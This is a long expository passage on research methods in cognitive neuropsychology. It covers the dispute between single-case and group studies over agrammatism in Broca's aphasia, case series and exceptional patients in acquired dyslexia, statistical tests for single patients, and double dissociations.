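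If healthy people all use the same system to do a task, differences between their scores are mostly noise, and psychologists have good reason to reduce it by averaging. A patient's score also depends on which components of that system the injury has disabled. A brain scan does not show which ones, because nobody knows in advance which part of the brain does which piece of grammatical work. The researcher has to infer which components are disabled from the patient's performance, which is what the study sets out to measure.

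Researchers who assume that several patients have lost the same component are guessing. *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* notes that lesions caused by natural disease are never exactly alike, and differ in size, distribution and effects. Patients who share a diagnosis may still have different kinds of damage, because doctors diagnose Broca's aphasia from a cluster of symptoms, mostly in speech, that more than one kind of damage could produce.

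An average over patients with different impairments can mislead. Suppose half the patients understand active sentences perfectly and guess at passives, while the other half guess at both. With two pictures to choose from, guessing gives 50%, so the group averages 75% on actives and 50% on passives. A reader would conclude that these patients have moderate trouble with actives, which is true of none of them. *Heterogeneity of deficits in developmental dyslexia and implications for methodology*, which applies Caramazza's argument to reading disorders, describes this as the worst case. In the best case, the average fits most of the group but hides the people who differ from it.

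A researcher could avoid the problem by testing every patient thoroughly enough to show that all have the same impairment. But those tests would already provide the evidence from each patient separately, so averaging would add little. Caramazza and McCloskey therefore concluded in *The case for single-patient studies* (1988) that valid inferences about normal cognition require analysing patients one at a time.

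On this view, a single patient can refute a theory. The researcher takes a theory of the normal system, supposes that some part is missing, and checks whether the remainder would produce the patient's full pattern of performance. If no damage to the proposed system would produce that pattern, the theory is wrong, provided the four assumptions hold. For example, if people use the same grammatical component to speak and to understand, anyone who loses it would have trouble with both. A patient who speaks without grammar but understands every kind of sentence would be a counterexample to that theory.

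Researchers did report such patients, but Kean objects that in every report with anatomical data, the damage was outside the left frontal lobe, where it should be in Broca's aphasia. One patient, for example, had damage in the parietal lobe. This objection matters a great deal for a theory of what Broca's area does, but much less for Caramazza, whose theories were about the components of the mind and made no claim about where they are. Some of the dispute came from this difference in aims.

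Caramazza also generalises without the random sample that a pollster relies on. He assumes that each patient once had the same cognitive system as everyone else, so findings from one patient can support a general theory. Another patient with different damage then provides a new test of the same theory rather than a repeat of the old one.

A single case can be a weak test of a theory because researchers usually decide what the patient has lost after seeing the results. If the theory has enough components, they can explain almost any single pattern of results by assuming that the patient has lost the right ones. The test is strict only when the patient completes many different tasks and the same supposed loss has to explain all the results.

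### The defence of groups

Zurif, Gardner and Brownell (1989), in *The case against the case against group studies*, denied that only single patients can support conclusions about normal function. They thought the choice between groups and single cases was unprofitable, and that researchers should instead ask how best to form abstractions useful to cognitive theory. They discussed agrammatism as an example.

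This is a serious reply, because Caramazza's method also abstracts. A patient's score on passive sentences is an average over many trials, often collected over weeks in which the patient tires, practises and perhaps recovers. Someone who accepts that average needs a reason to reject an average over similar patients. Caramazza's reason was that trials from one patient come from one damaged system, whereas trials from several patients may come from differently damaged systems. If patients who share a diagnosis behaved alike on theoretically interesting tasks, that reason would be much weaker. Experiments can test whether they do, but only if researchers look at more than averages.

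Robertson and colleagues (1993), in *Cognitive neuropsychology is more than single-case studies*, responded to a paper that equated cognitive neuropsychology with single-case work. They argued that group designs are the best way to study whether cognition is modular. A patient who passes one task and fails another may have found the failed task harder, and a difference that recurs across patients with similar damage is easier to interpret. They also argued that researchers should combine methods and populations to test for reorganisation after an injury, which would violate transparency, and should draw on brain anatomy as well as behaviour. Research on amnesia supports them on anatomy, since it took experiments on monkeys to show that damage to the nearby cortex explained a memory problem that researchers had attributed to the amygdala.

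But most of the ways the four assumptions can fail also affect group studies. If many patients adopt the same trick for coping with a task, the group average will reflect it. If the components of the mind are not separate, averaging will not separate them. Groups also have their own problems, such as mixing mild and severe cases, or patients whose strokes destroyed different neighbouring regions.

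Studying a group protects most clearly against being misled by a patient who was unusual before the injury. One such patient among forty barely changes an average, but may be the only patient in a single-case study. Researchers can also reduce this risk without averaging, by looking for other individuals with the same pattern. Single cases can in turn support group studies, because studying a few patients closely can show whether a group result describes anyone in the group.

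### How safe is the universality assumption?

In 1564, the surgeon Leonardo Botallo announced that he had found a passage between the two sides of the heart. He had seen it in calves, pigs and dogs, and claimed that humans had a smaller one. Bartolomeo and colleagues explain that every fetus has this passage, but it normally disappears by adulthood. Botallo had seen a few hearts in which it persisted, and took an anomaly for normal anatomy. They warn that a neuropsychologist who generalises from one patient could make the same mistake.

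They also give examples of healthy people whose brains differ in ways that affect behaviour. Most people asked to mark the middle of a horizontal line place the mark slightly too far left. In a study by Michel Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues, the size of this error correlated with the size of a fibre tract in the right hemisphere that connects the frontal and parietal lobes. Three participants erred to the right, and their corresponding tract was larger in the left hemisphere. If one of them later had a stroke, a researcher who assumed the usual arrangement could misinterpret the results.

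Learning also changes the brain. In people who cannot read, the region that responds specifically to words in literate people responds strongly to faces and tools. As people learn to read, some of the response to faces shifts to the right hemisphere. People differ even more after an injury. Some patients recover a function as the brain reorganises, while others get by with a new strategy. Bartolomeo and colleagues note that it is hard to tell how much of this reflects differences from before the injury.

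These findings are strongest as evidence against the idea that everyone's brain is laid out the same way, which Caramazza's argument does not require. Two people can have the same grammatical system in different parts of the brain, as may be true of left-handers with speech in the right hemisphere. The evidence on literacy comes closer to challenging his assumption that people share the same cognitive components, since a reader plausibly has one that a non-reader lacks. Researchers can handle this difference by comparing readers with other readers.

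Coltheart concluded in his later review that all four assumptions remain defensible. Medina (2017) also regards them as valid, and attributes the decline in single-patient work since its peak to practical difficulties with patients and to sociological factors, not to flaws in the method. Caramazza and Coltheart had pointed out that ordinary cognitive psychology also depends on universality. A psychologist who averages over thirty students assumes that they all do the task in the same way. If they don't, the average may also describe none of them. A group study can reduce the influence of one unusual person, but it still requires some assumption about how similar people are.

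Another problem is that researchers are more likely to write up a patient who shows a striking contrast between two abilities than one who shows an unremarkable mixture. *Category-selective deficits are the exception and not the rule* notes that this selection, together with differences that predate the injury, may explain some celebrated cases. It recommends checking where each striking patient falls within the range of similar patients, which is good advice even for someone who fully accepts universality.

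### The trace-deletion hypothesis

The linguist Yosef Grodzinsky proposed a theory of Broca's aphasia that made an unusually precise prediction, without which the dispute might have stayed abstract. The prediction concerns reversible sentences, in which either noun could plausibly be doing the action. "The rider was kicked by the horse" is reversible because a rider could also kick a horse, so the listener has to use grammar to understand it. A listener can understand "the apple is eaten by the boy" without using grammar, because apples don't eat boys.

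According to the linguistic theory Grodzinsky used, a verb like "kick" gives a role to the noun on each side of it. In "the horse kicked the rider", the horse comes before the verb and does the kicking, and the rider comes after it and gets kicked. In the passive sentence, the rider has moved from its place after the verb to the front. It leaves behind a silent marker called a trace:

the rider was kicked [trace] by the horse

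The verb gives the role of being kicked to the trace, and the trace passes it on to the rider.

The trace-deletion hypothesis is that people with Broca's aphasia lose these traces. The grammar then assigns the rider no role, so the patient falls back on a rule of thumb that the first noun is the one acting. But "by" still identifies the horse as the kicker, so the patient has two candidates for the kicker and none for the kicked, and has to guess. In an active sentence, the rule of thumb and the grammar agree, so the patient answers correctly.

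The same reasoning applies to more complicated sentences. Patients should understand "the horse that kicked the rider", where the nouns are in the usual order, but guess at "the rider that the horse kicked".

Researchers usually test this by showing a patient two pictures, one of a horse kicking a rider and one of a rider kicking a horse, and asking which one matches the sentence. The theory predicts that each patient, not only the group as a whole, will do well on active sentences and score about 50% on passive ones.

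Near-chance scores on passives would not prove that traces are missing. *Thematic Integration Impairments in Primary Progressive Aphasia* describes a rival view, the slow-syntax hypothesis, which holds that patients keep their knowledge of grammar but build the structure of a sentence too slowly to use it. This slowness could also produce near-chance scores. A picture-choice task records only the final answer, so it does little to distinguish lost knowledge from slow processing.

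### The same average from two different groups

Suppose that ten patients each hear 20 passive sentences and choose between two pictures for each one. If all ten guess, they will average about 10 correct answers, or 50%. The group will also average 50% if five patients understand passives and get 90% right, while the other five almost always take the first noun to be the one acting and get 10% right.

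The averages are the same, but the spread of the scores is not. For a large number of such patients,

variance of scores = n × m × (1 − m) + n × (n − 1) × s²

where n is the number of trials, m is the average accuracy and s is the standard deviation of the patients' true accuracies. The first part comes from luck alone, and the second from real differences between patients. When everyone guesses, s is zero and the variance is 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5, so the standard deviation is about 2.2 trials. In the divided group, s is 0.4, which adds 20 × 19 × 0.16 = 60.8 to the variance and raises the standard deviation to about 8.1.

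| True accuracy of the ten patients | Average score out of 20 | Standard deviation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| All at 50% | 10 | 2.2 |
| Five at 60%, five at 40% | 10 | 3.0 |
| Five at 90%, five at 10% | 10 | 8.1 |

So the statement "patients with Broca's aphasia are at chance on passives" could be true of the average but false of every patient. This supports Caramazza's warning about averages, but a group study could answer him by comparing the whole distribution of scores with the one that guessing would produce.

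The method can miss small differences between patients when the group is small. In the middle row of the table, half of the ten patients do slightly better than guessers and half do slightly worse. With only ten patients and 20 trials each, a standard test of whether scores vary more than they would by luck usually misses this. Scores that closely match guessing can therefore rule out a sharply divided group, but not smaller differences.

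### Coin tosses and published patients

In 1996 Rita Berndt, Charlotte Mitchum and Anne Haendiges pooled published results on how agrammatic patients understand reversible sentences. Some patients did well on actives and guessed on passives, as Grodzinsky's theory predicts, but others showed different patterns. The meta-analysis suggested that the theory described one kind of patient among several, and that an average over all of them would therefore be hard to interpret.

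Grodzinsky, Piñango and colleagues (1999) argued in *The critical role of group studies in neuropsychology* that much of this diversity was due to chance. They set explicit criteria for Broca's aphasia and pooled the published scores of the patients who met them. Comprehension was above chance on actives and other sentences with the usual word order, and at chance on passives and other sentences with moved nouns. They then compared the distribution of individual scores on passives with that of a series of fair coin tosses, and called the two "virtually identical".

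Their argument is strongest against short case studies. A patient who guesses on 20 trials has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. Among forty such patients, the chance that at least one scores that well is about 57%. A researcher who happened to study that patient might report that someone with Broca's aphasia understands passives, and conclude that the theory is wrong. Grodzinsky and colleagues concluded that group studies are necessary, because one patient's results, without a group's for comparison, may give "a distorted picture of the pathological reality."

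They conceded that if scores on passives vary like coin tosses, a clinician cannot use the scores to diagnose a particular patient, even though they describe the group.

Researchers can guard against a lucky score by testing more patients or by giving the same patient more sentences. A guesser has less than one chance in a million of getting at least 75 out of 100 right. The lucky-guesser argument is therefore a reason to distrust single-case studies with few trials, but not the intensive studies that Caramazza recommended, in which a patient might answer hundreds of questions.

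Drai and Grodzinsky (1999), in *Comprehension regularity in Broca's aphasia*, examined the data that Berndt and her colleagues had pooled. They reported that these scores had nearly the same statistical structure when properly analysed, and rejected a suggestion that Grodzinsky's team had selected their data to get the result they wanted. The two sides were now drawing opposite conclusions from largely the same kind of evidence.

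In *Agrammatic Broca's aphasia is not associated with a unique pattern of comprehension*, Caramazza, Capitani and colleagues (2001) reexamined the sample used by Grodzinsky and colleagues. They argued that the statistical reasoning was flawed and that a substantial number of the patients did not show the predicted pattern. The patients instead showed several distinct patterns.

A sample's scores on passives can match the coin tosses even if some patients contradict the theory. The theory predicts good performance on actives and chance performance on passives, so a patient who guesses at both fits the coin tosses but contradicts the theory. Researchers can find that patient only by looking at both scores for the same person, not from the distribution of passive scores alone. A match is also only limited evidence that everyone is guessing, because in a modest sample the scores of a mixed group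 may look much the same.

### The 38 Italian patients

Caramazza, Capasso and colleagues (2005), in *Patterns of comprehension performance in agrammatic Broca's aphasia*, analysed new data from 38 Italian speakers with Broca's aphasia, all with verified damage to Broca's area. The patients matched reversible active and passive sentences to pictures. Only 15%, about six people, were above chance on actives and at chance on passives.

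If the theory were true of everyone, testing each patient's performance on passive sentences with the usual 5% error rate should have wrongly placed about two of the 38 outside the range of guessing. Far more fell outside it. If the 38 are treated as a random sample of such patients, finding the predicted pattern in six of them is compatible with a prevalence of roughly 7% to 30%, so the pattern is very unlikely to be typical.

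The figure of 15% may even be too high, because patients count as "at chance" whenever the researcher cannot show otherwise, even if they are not guessing. On a 20-item test, for instance, a patient who truly gets 65% of passives right would score below 15 about three-quarters of the time, which is too low to rule out guessing.

Caramazza and colleagues also compared the distribution of patients' scores with the one expected under guessing, a method Grodzinsky's team had introduced. On passives, the two distributions differed because many more patients than expected scored better than chance. This is important evidence because it comes from a method that defenders of group studies had used themselves. It also shows that group data can be used against a theory about a group, which nobody on Caramazza's side had reason to deny. He objected to using averages to infer how the normal mind works,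 and here he was counting individuals who did or did not fit a prediction.

Requiring verified damage partly answers Kean's complaint that researchers had grouped patients without controlling for lesion site. But later stroke research on speech found that damage to Broca's area seldom occurs alone. *Neural Correlates of Processing Passive Sentences* notes that strokes causing agrammatic aphasia often extend well into the temporal and parietal lobes, and that studies linking complex sentences to particular lesions have had mixed results. Some of the variation among the 38 patients may therefore come from damage outside Broca's area. That would leave open what Broca's area contributes, but it would confirm Caramazza's premise that patients with the same diagnosis, and even damage to the same named area, can have different impairments.

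The study is good evidence against trace deletion as a general account of Broca's aphasia, but weaker evidence about the six or so patients who did fit that account. One of them might really have lost the use of traces, and by Caramazza's reasoning, a theory of normal grammar would still have to explain a well-documented patient of that kind.

### Whether analysing distributions answers the objection

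Drai and Grodzinsky (2005) replied with a larger collection of published results, from 69 patients tested on nearly 6,000 sentences. They allowed each patient to have a different true accuracy, rather than comparing the scores with a single coin as before. They described how accuracy varied across patients with a beta distribution, a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 100%. For any two kinds of sentence, they could then test whether one curve described the scores on both or whether two were needed.

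This method has two advantages over comparing average percentages. It gives more weight to a patient tested on 60 sentences than to one tested on ten. The curve also does not have to be bell-shaped, so it can represent a group with many high scores and a few very low ones.

Drai and Grodzinsky sorted the sentences in three ways: by complexity, by whether they were active or passive, and by whether a noun had moved. The last two are hard to separate in English, because English passives also change the order of the nouns. They therefore included other languages, some of which allow passives without that change. They found that movement divided the scores most clearly, and that the deficit was highly robust for the group.

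They acknowledged that patients varied, and they had weak evidence that the variation was greater for sentences with movement. They had not compared Broca's aphasia with other kinds of aphasia, so they could not establish that the deficit was specific to it. They also said they were not contributing to the conceptual issues in neuropsychology.

Their conclusion is weaker than the 1999 claim by Grodzinsky and colleagues, who argued that all patients guess at passives and that their scores differ by chance. A model in which patients' true accuracies vary does not require this. The model supports the claim that movement makes sentences harder for the group as a whole, which could be true even if some patients understood these sentences well and others consistently misinterpreted them. This is compatible with the several patterns that Caramazza and his colleagues had found.

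Analyzing the distribution of scores avoids the objection that an average may not describe any patient. In the example with 20 trials, it easily distinguishes a group of ten guessers from a group of five good and five bad comprehenders. If researchers also plot each patient's score on active sentences against their score on passive ones, they can identify the patients who guess at both.

The deeper difficulty remains that patients can get the same score for different reasons. One may guess at passive sentences because his representation of them lacks traces, another because he can't hold the sentence in mind, and a third because she misses the grammatical endings. All three would score at about chance. Even if the group's scores fit the predicted distribution perfectly, that would not show that the patients had lost the same component, which Caramazza thought nobody was entitled to assume.

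Kean and Charlotte Koster asked 18 Dutch speakers with Broca's aphasia and 36 healthy adults to judge whether sentences were grammatical, and then asked what the sentences meant. One sentence was the Dutch for "Hans promised Thomas not to talk about himself", and the question was who would not be talked about. All the healthy adults accepted such sentences and understood them. Most of the patients accepted them too, but only four consistently gave the right meaning. The other 14 sometimes named the right person and sometimes the wrong one. Judging by the yes-or-no answers to these sentences alone, most of the patients would have looked much like healthy speakers, although all of them were inconsistent when they judged ungrammatical sentences.

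Kean and Koster found the difference in understanding by asking each person another question. More yes-or-no judgements of the same sentences would not have revealed it. Similarly, to find out why patients guess at passives, researchers have to give each patient further tests, such as tests of memory or grammatical endings, with enough trials to tell a real difficulty from bad luck. They can test many patients this way and report each patient's results separately, in a case series. Nickels, Howard and Best (2012) defend such designs in *On the use of Different Methodologies in Cognitive Neuropsychology*, but add that the choice of patients, including how alike they are, limits which theoretical claims the results can support.

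## Reading disorders, where trends across patients met exceptions

A stroke or a degenerative brain disease can leave someone who used to read well unable to read certain kinds of words. Neuropsychologists call this acquired dyslexia. People with phonological dyslexia can read many familiar words but struggle with nonwords (pronounceable made-up words such as "dake"). People with surface dyslexia read nonwords and regular words well but mispronounce irregular ones, so that "pint" comes out rhyming with "mint".

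For each disorder, researchers found a trend in a case series but also had to explain a patient who did not fit it. They used both the trends and the exceptions to choose between the same two theories of reading.

### Two theories of reading aloud

According to the dual-route theory, readers have a mental store of whole written words and a separate set of rules for turning letters into sounds. They need the rules to read nonwords aloud and the store to pronounce irregular words such as "pint" correctly. In this theory, phonological dyslexia results from losing the rules, and surface dyslexia from losing the store. Either loss could occur in someone whose speech and understanding are otherwise normal.

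The triangle model is a connectionist model, a network of simple units that learns by adjusting the strength of its connections. Its three parts represent spelling, sound and meaning, and it has no store of whole words. As the network learns, the direct path from spelling to sound becomes specialised for regular words, and irregular words come to depend more on meaning. On this theory, surface dyslexia results from losing word meanings, and phonological dyslexia results from a general weakness in phonology, the handling of speech sounds, which impairs the reading of nonwords most because they have no meaning to support them.

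The triangle model predicts that a reading disorder will occur alongside a wider problem in speech or meaning, while the dual-route theory allows the two to occur separately. *Impact of cerebellar stroke on established and emergent reading skills* notes that researchers still disagree about which theory is right.

### Twelve patients with poor nonword reading, and H.B.

In *Unlocking the Nature of the Phonological–Deep Dyslexia Continuum*, Crisp and Lambon Ralph (2006) gave 12 stroke patients the same 29 tests over six to ten sessions. All 12 read nonwords worse than healthy adults. They also had trouble with phonological tasks that involved no reading, such as removing the first sound from the spoken nonword "vage" to leave "age". Patients who did worse on these tasks tended to read fewer nonwords correctly (r = 0.56, one-tailed p = 0.04). The correlation excluded one patient, RS, who had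 a severe problem hearing speech sounds.

With only 11 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.06 to 0.87. The individual scores show how much one patient can affect the correlation in a series this small.

| Patient | Phonological tasks (out of 96) | Nonwords read correctly (out of 102) |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 71 | 39 |
| LR | 67 | 2 |
| DB | 61 | 54 |
| TJ | 19 | 5 |
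| PG | Unable to continue | 20 |

Giving a score of zero to the three patients who could not continue with the phonological tasks reproduces the published correlation. The correlation would be 0.81 without LR and 0.48 without DB. LR did almost as well as AB on the phonological tasks but read almost no nonwords. A dual-route theorist could say that LR had lost the letter-to-sound rules, and a supporter of the triangle model could blame damage to the connections between spelling and sound.

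Crisp and Lambon Ralph had other evidence that the problem went beyond reading. They asked the patients to repeat a spoken word, say their own name for five seconds, and then repeat the word again. The delay made nonwords much harder to repeat than real words, and the gap was nearly as large as in reading aloud. One patient began to make errors of meaning, saying "emulsion" for "paint". Healthy adults did not show this pattern.

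In 2005 David Howard and Lyndsey Nickels described two patients, H.B. and M.M.G., with severe phonological impairments. Both were poor at repeating nonwords, remembering strings of digits and separating the first sound of a spoken nonword from the rest. M.M.G. also read nonwords badly, as the phonological account predicts, but H.B. read them with normal accuracy and speed. Nickels and colleagues conclude that a phonological impairment does not necessarily cause phonological dyslexia.

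They also suggest that cause and effect may be reversed. Healthy people use their knowledge of spelling to help them take spoken words apart, so a patient who loses that knowledge may do worse on phonological tasks. This would produce the same correlation in a case series.

H.B.'s case refutes the claim that phonological damage always impairs nonword reading, but such damage may still impair it in many other patients. A defender of the phonological account could reply that H.B. had lost a part of phonology that reading does not require. Crisp and Lambon Ralph had noted that earlier studies did not specify which aspects of phonology were critical. This reply would narrow the theory, and its defenders would need to identify the critical part by some test other than nonword reading.

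### How the choice of patients shapes a correlation

Crisp and Lambon Ralph would have been very unlikely to recruit a patient like H.B. They recruited the first 12 people who showed at least one of three symptoms when reading aloud: reading real words better than nonwords, reading concrete words better than abstract ones, or making errors of meaning, such as reading "sergeant" as "soldier".

Nickels and colleagues consider this sample suitable for Crisp and Lambon Ralph's main question, whether phonological dyslexia is distinct from deep dyslexia, in which patients make errors of meaning. Crisp and Lambon Ralph found no clear boundary between the two. Eleven of the 12 patients read concrete words better than abstract ones, a symptom researchers had associated with deep dyslexia, but only four made many errors of meaning.

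The sample was less suitable for showing that poor phonology causes poor nonword reading. To test that, researchers need to recruit people with impaired phonology, regardless of how well they read, and count how many read nonwords normally. The same problem affects 17 patients with phonological dyslexia reported in a 1996 journal issue, all of whom had phonological impairments. These cases suggest that people with phonological dyslexia usually have poor phonology, but they don't show whether most people with poor phonology have the reading disorder.

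Selecting patients by symptom can also hide a correlation. If everyone in a sample reads badly, their reading scores vary less, and any relationship with another ability is harder to see. For example, if reading and another ability correlate at 0.7 among stroke patients in general, and the scores follow a bell curve, the expected correlation falls to about 0.5 when a researcher recruits only the worse half of the readers.

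The way patients are selected can also create a correlation. In a hypothetical group of 100 stroke patients, 25 have both poor phonology and poor nonword reading, 25 have only poor phonology, 25 have only poor nonword reading and 25 have neither, so the two problems are unrelated. A researcher who recruits only patients with at least one problem leaves out the last 25. In the resulting sample, everyone with normal phonology reads nonwords badly, but only half of those with poor phonology do, so the two problems have a correlation of −0.5.

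Nickels and colleagues recommend that a series testing a causal claim include people selected for each impairment independently. The example shows why researchers should then analyse the samples separately. Researchers could also recruit people by injury, as Boukrina, Barrett and colleagues (2015) did in *Neurally dissociable cognitive components of reading deficits in subacute stroke*, a study of 11 people within five weeks of a left-hemisphere stroke. This includes good readers as well as poor ones. However, some people will have had large strokes that damaged several unrelated abilities, which can make those abilities appear related.

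### Fifty-one patients with semantic dementia, and E.M.

Semantic dementia is a disease that gradually destroys a person's knowledge of what words and objects mean. Anna Woollams and colleagues (2007) analysed 100 sets of reading-aloud scores from 51 people with the disease, some of whom were tested more than once. A combined measure of how well patients still understood meaning explained half of the variation in their accuracy in reading irregular words, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7.

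Three of the 51 patients read irregular words better than expected given how much meaning they had lost. Two years earlier, Blazely, Coltheart and Casey had described E.M., another patient with semantic dementia, who read much better than her difficulty in naming pictures would suggest. If meaning is necessary for reading irregular words, as the triangle model seems to imply, these patients should have read them poorly.

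In *Case series investigations in cognitive neuropsychology*, Schwartz and Dell (2010) describe how supporters of the triangle model explained the exceptions. Woollams and colleagues proposed that healthy people differ in how much they rely on meaning when they read aloud. They trained many instances of the network with different amounts of help from meaning, then weakened that help and added noise to imitate the disease. Accuracy fell most on irregular words, especially rare ones, as it had in the patients. Networks that had relied less on meaning could lose more of it before their reading suffered. A later model by Katia Dilkina, James McClelland and David Plaut also reproduced cases like E.M.'s by varying where the brain had shrunk and how well the direct path from spelling to sound had worked before the illness.

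Dual-route theorists explain the same facts by anatomy. *Finite case series or infinite single-case studies?* (Lambon Ralph, Patterson and Plaut, 2011) reports that Coltheart regarded the association between meaning and reading as accidental. In his view, the two abilities are unrelated, but the disease usually damages both. E.M. would then be a patient whose disease had damaged meaning but spared the store of written words. The dual-route theory also predicts that the ability to read irregular words should correlate with the ability to recognise real words among strings of letters, because both depend on that store. Lambon Ralph and colleagues prefer the triangle model but accept that this prediction was correct.

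Woollams and colleagues pointed out that all three exceptions developed surface dyslexia as their disease progressed. This fits Woollams and colleagues' account, but it also fits Coltheart's, since a spreading disease would eventually reach the store of written words.

Their explanation of the exceptions is also easy to fit afterwards, because a modeller who can choose how much each network relies on meaning can account for many unusual patients. Schwartz and Dell note that neither modelling study had evidence that the patients had differed in reading experience or similar ways before their illness. Measuring such differences directly would make the explanation much easier to test.

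Individual words provide better evidence against an anatomical accident. Crisp and Lambon Ralph cite a 1994 study by Kim Graham, John Hodges and Karalyn Patterson, which found that what patients still knew about a thing predicted how accurately they read its name. Damage to two unrelated systems would not obviously produce this word-by-word match. The match might still arise if rare words are both easier to forget and harder to read, so researchers need to compare words that are equally common.

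Loss of meaning may not be the only cause of surface dyslexia. Gvion and Friedmann (2016), in *A Principled Relation between Reading and Naming in Acquired and Developmental Anomia*, studied 16 Hebrew speakers who had difficulty retrieving the spoken forms of words, eight because of brain damage and eight with a developmental form. They attribute surface dyslexia in such people to this difficulty, which forces readers to sound words out from their letters. They selected participants by the supposed cause rather than the reading symptom, so the sample could have included someone who had the impairment but read normally.

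### Predictions that need one patient and predictions that need many

Schwartz and Dell accept that an average may describe none of the patients, as Caramazza had warned. They defend the case series because it keeps each person's scores and uses the differences between people as evidence. Michael McCloskey had asked what researchers gain by combining results after studying every patient individually. Schwartz and Dell answer that some theories predict how scores should vary together across patients, which one patient's scores cannot show.

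Early reports on picture naming described some patients who almost always made errors of meaning, such as saying "dog" for a cat, and others who mostly produced nonwords. This suggested that the two kinds of error had separate causes. In 1997 Dell, Schwartz and colleagues tested 21 patients and found that errors of meaning predominated in mild cases, while severe cases produced many nonwords. Much of the contrast between the patients in the earlier reports could therefore come from differences in severity.

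A larger series of 94 patients showed that severity was not the whole explanation. Schwartz, Dell and colleagues used a model with two kinds of damage, one to the links between meanings and words and the other to the links between words and sounds. The model fitted most of the patients, but nine made almost exclusively errors of meaning, which it did not predict. Further tests explained all but three of these nine, and Schwartz and Dell treat those three as a challenge to the theory.

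Nickels and colleagues agree that case series are valuable, and they use an earlier version of this model to explain why researchers need both methods. The model allows only certain combinations of error rates, so a single patient outside that range is evidence against it. It also implies that patients who make a larger share of semantic errors should have a larger share of phonological errors that are real words, such as "mat" for "cat". Testing this prediction requires comparing patients, and Nickels and Howard did not find the expected relationship in a 1995 case series.

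Lambon Ralph and colleagues prefer case series to single-case studies. They would now study a single case only if they could not find another similar patient, because one patient gives no basis for estimating how much people vary. Halai, Woollams and Lambon Ralph (2017), in *Using principal component analysis to capture individual differences*, warn that relying on single cases could lead to "as many theories as there are patients".

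This warning is less persuasive when researchers use the patients to test a common theory, as they did with H.B. and E.M. Nickels and colleagues also argue that researchers who study a series of patients usually give each one fewer tests and may miss revealing errors. They cite M.K., who sometimes said "beer" when he saw a picture of a bear. He seemed to have retrieved the word's spelling and then sounded it out wrongly. Scoring his answers only as right or wrong would have hidden this.

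### How to tell a real exception from noise

An exception counts against a theory only if the patient's scores are reliable. The researcher must first establish whether a low score is unusual for a healthy person, usually with only a small control group for comparison. The obvious method is to calculate a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the patient's score and the control average, but this uses the average and standard deviation of those few people as if they were the exact values for the whole healthy population.

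In 1998 John Crawford and David Howell proposed a test that allows for this uncertainty:

t = (patient's score − control mean) / (s × √((n + 1) / n))

Here n is the number of controls and s is the standard deviation of their scores. The researcher compares the result to a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has wider tails than a normal distribution when n is small.

Suppose a patient scores 60 on a reading test, while ten controls average 80 with a standard deviation of 8. The formula gives t = −20 / (8 × √1.1) = −2.38 and a two-tailed p of about 0.04. The z-score is −2.5, which gives a p of about 0.01. The next table shows how the result changes with the number of controls if their average and standard deviation stay the same.

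| Controls | Test statistic | Two-tailed p |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −2.28 | 0.08 |
| 10 | −2.38 | 0.04 |
| 20 | −2.44 | 0.02 |
| Treated as the whole population (z-score) | −2.50 | 0.01 |

A researcher who uses z-scores and a 5% threshold will wrongly classify about 9% of healthy people as abnormal if the control group has ten people, and about 15% if it has five.

The Crawford–Howell test assumes that healthy people's scores follow a bell curve. On an easy task nearly all controls may get full marks, so one or two mistakes can make a patient look impaired. The controls must also resemble the patient. In *Single case-control design for the study of the neuropsychological deficits and dissociations* (2020), Ferreira-Correia, Anderson and colleagues used the test to study a rare genetic disease in South Africa. They compared patients with groups of about 20 healthy people matched for age, schooling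 and ethnicity, because foreign norms can make healthy South Africans look impaired. They excluded tasks on which all the controls scored the same or the scores were extremely skewed.

Showing that an ability is intact is harder. With the ten controls in the example, a patient who scores 62 counts as normal at the 5% threshold despite being more than two standard deviations below average. A patient could seem to have one impaired and one intact ability when both scores are almost equally poor. To establish a dissociation, researchers also need to test whether the difference between the patient's two scores is unusually large compared with the same difference in controls. H.B.'s normal reading speed also matters, because a patient who read every nonword correctly but took several seconds over each would not be reading normally.

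Chance can also produce exceptions, as it can with scores on passive sentences. If 5% of ordinary patients score above the expected range by chance, a series of 51 patients should include two or three who do.

An exception can also come from an unrelated problem. A patient who hears badly may fail to match spoken words to pictures and so seem to have lost the words' meanings. That patient's naming then looks surprisingly good. Schwartz and Dell suggest giving extra tests to patients who depart from the trend. Nickels and colleagues object that this can produce a false explanation. If researchers test hearing only in the exceptional patient, they cannot know whether patients who fit the trend hear just as badly, so they should give the extra tests to everyone.

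### Double dissociations without separate modules

A single dissociation may arise because one task is harder than the other. Difficulty alone cannot explain a double dissociation, in which two patients have opposite patterns, such as one who can read "pint" but not "dake" and another who can read "dake" but not "pint". Neuropsychologists have often concluded from such pairs that the two tasks depend on separate parts, or modules, of the mind.

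In 1995 David Plaut challenged this inference with a connectionist network that read words by way of their meaning. It had no separate modules for concrete and abstract words, yet some kinds of damage left it better at concrete words than abstract ones, and other kinds did the reverse. Lesions of equal size could also have different effects. A researcher who studied only two damaged networks with striking, opposite patterns might wrongly conclude that the network had a module for each kind of word.

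One reply is that the double dissociation still reflected a real difference within the network, because some parts had become more important for one kind of word than for the other. Plaut's result shows that this specialisation need not correspond to recognisably separate modules, but it does not show that human readers lack modules. To explain a particular double dissociation without them, a model has to reproduce the patterns that researchers find in people.

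In 2006, Anne Castles, Timothy Bates and Max Coltheart analysed data from more than 3,000 people, mostly children, who had not been selected for reading problems. Most of them read irregular words about as well as nonwords. But a small minority were severely impaired on irregular words and close to average on nonwords, and others showed the opposite pattern. The researchers counted these exceptions as evidence against a connectionist model of learning to read, because the model could not simulate pure cases of either kind. Their evidence concerned developmental difficulties and one model, so it does not rule out connectionist explanations of reading after brain damage.

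Plaut's point about unusual lesions still applies to pairs of patients whom researchers notice for their striking results. Lambon Ralph and colleagues recommend giving the same tests to two contrasting series of patients. If the differences between the series are much larger than the differences among patients within each series, a few unusual lesions are unlikely to explain the contrast.

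## Why linking brain scans to behaviour took thousands of people

The patients in the reading studies had large injuries and obvious impairments. Many researchers want to explain much smaller differences, such as why one healthy person has a better memory than another. In a brain-wide association study, they measure a feature of the brain and a trait in many people, then calculate the correlation between the two. The feature might be the thickness of the cortex at one spot, or functional connectivity, which is how closely activity in two regions rises and falls together during a scan. They usually repeat the calculation for thousands of features across the brain.

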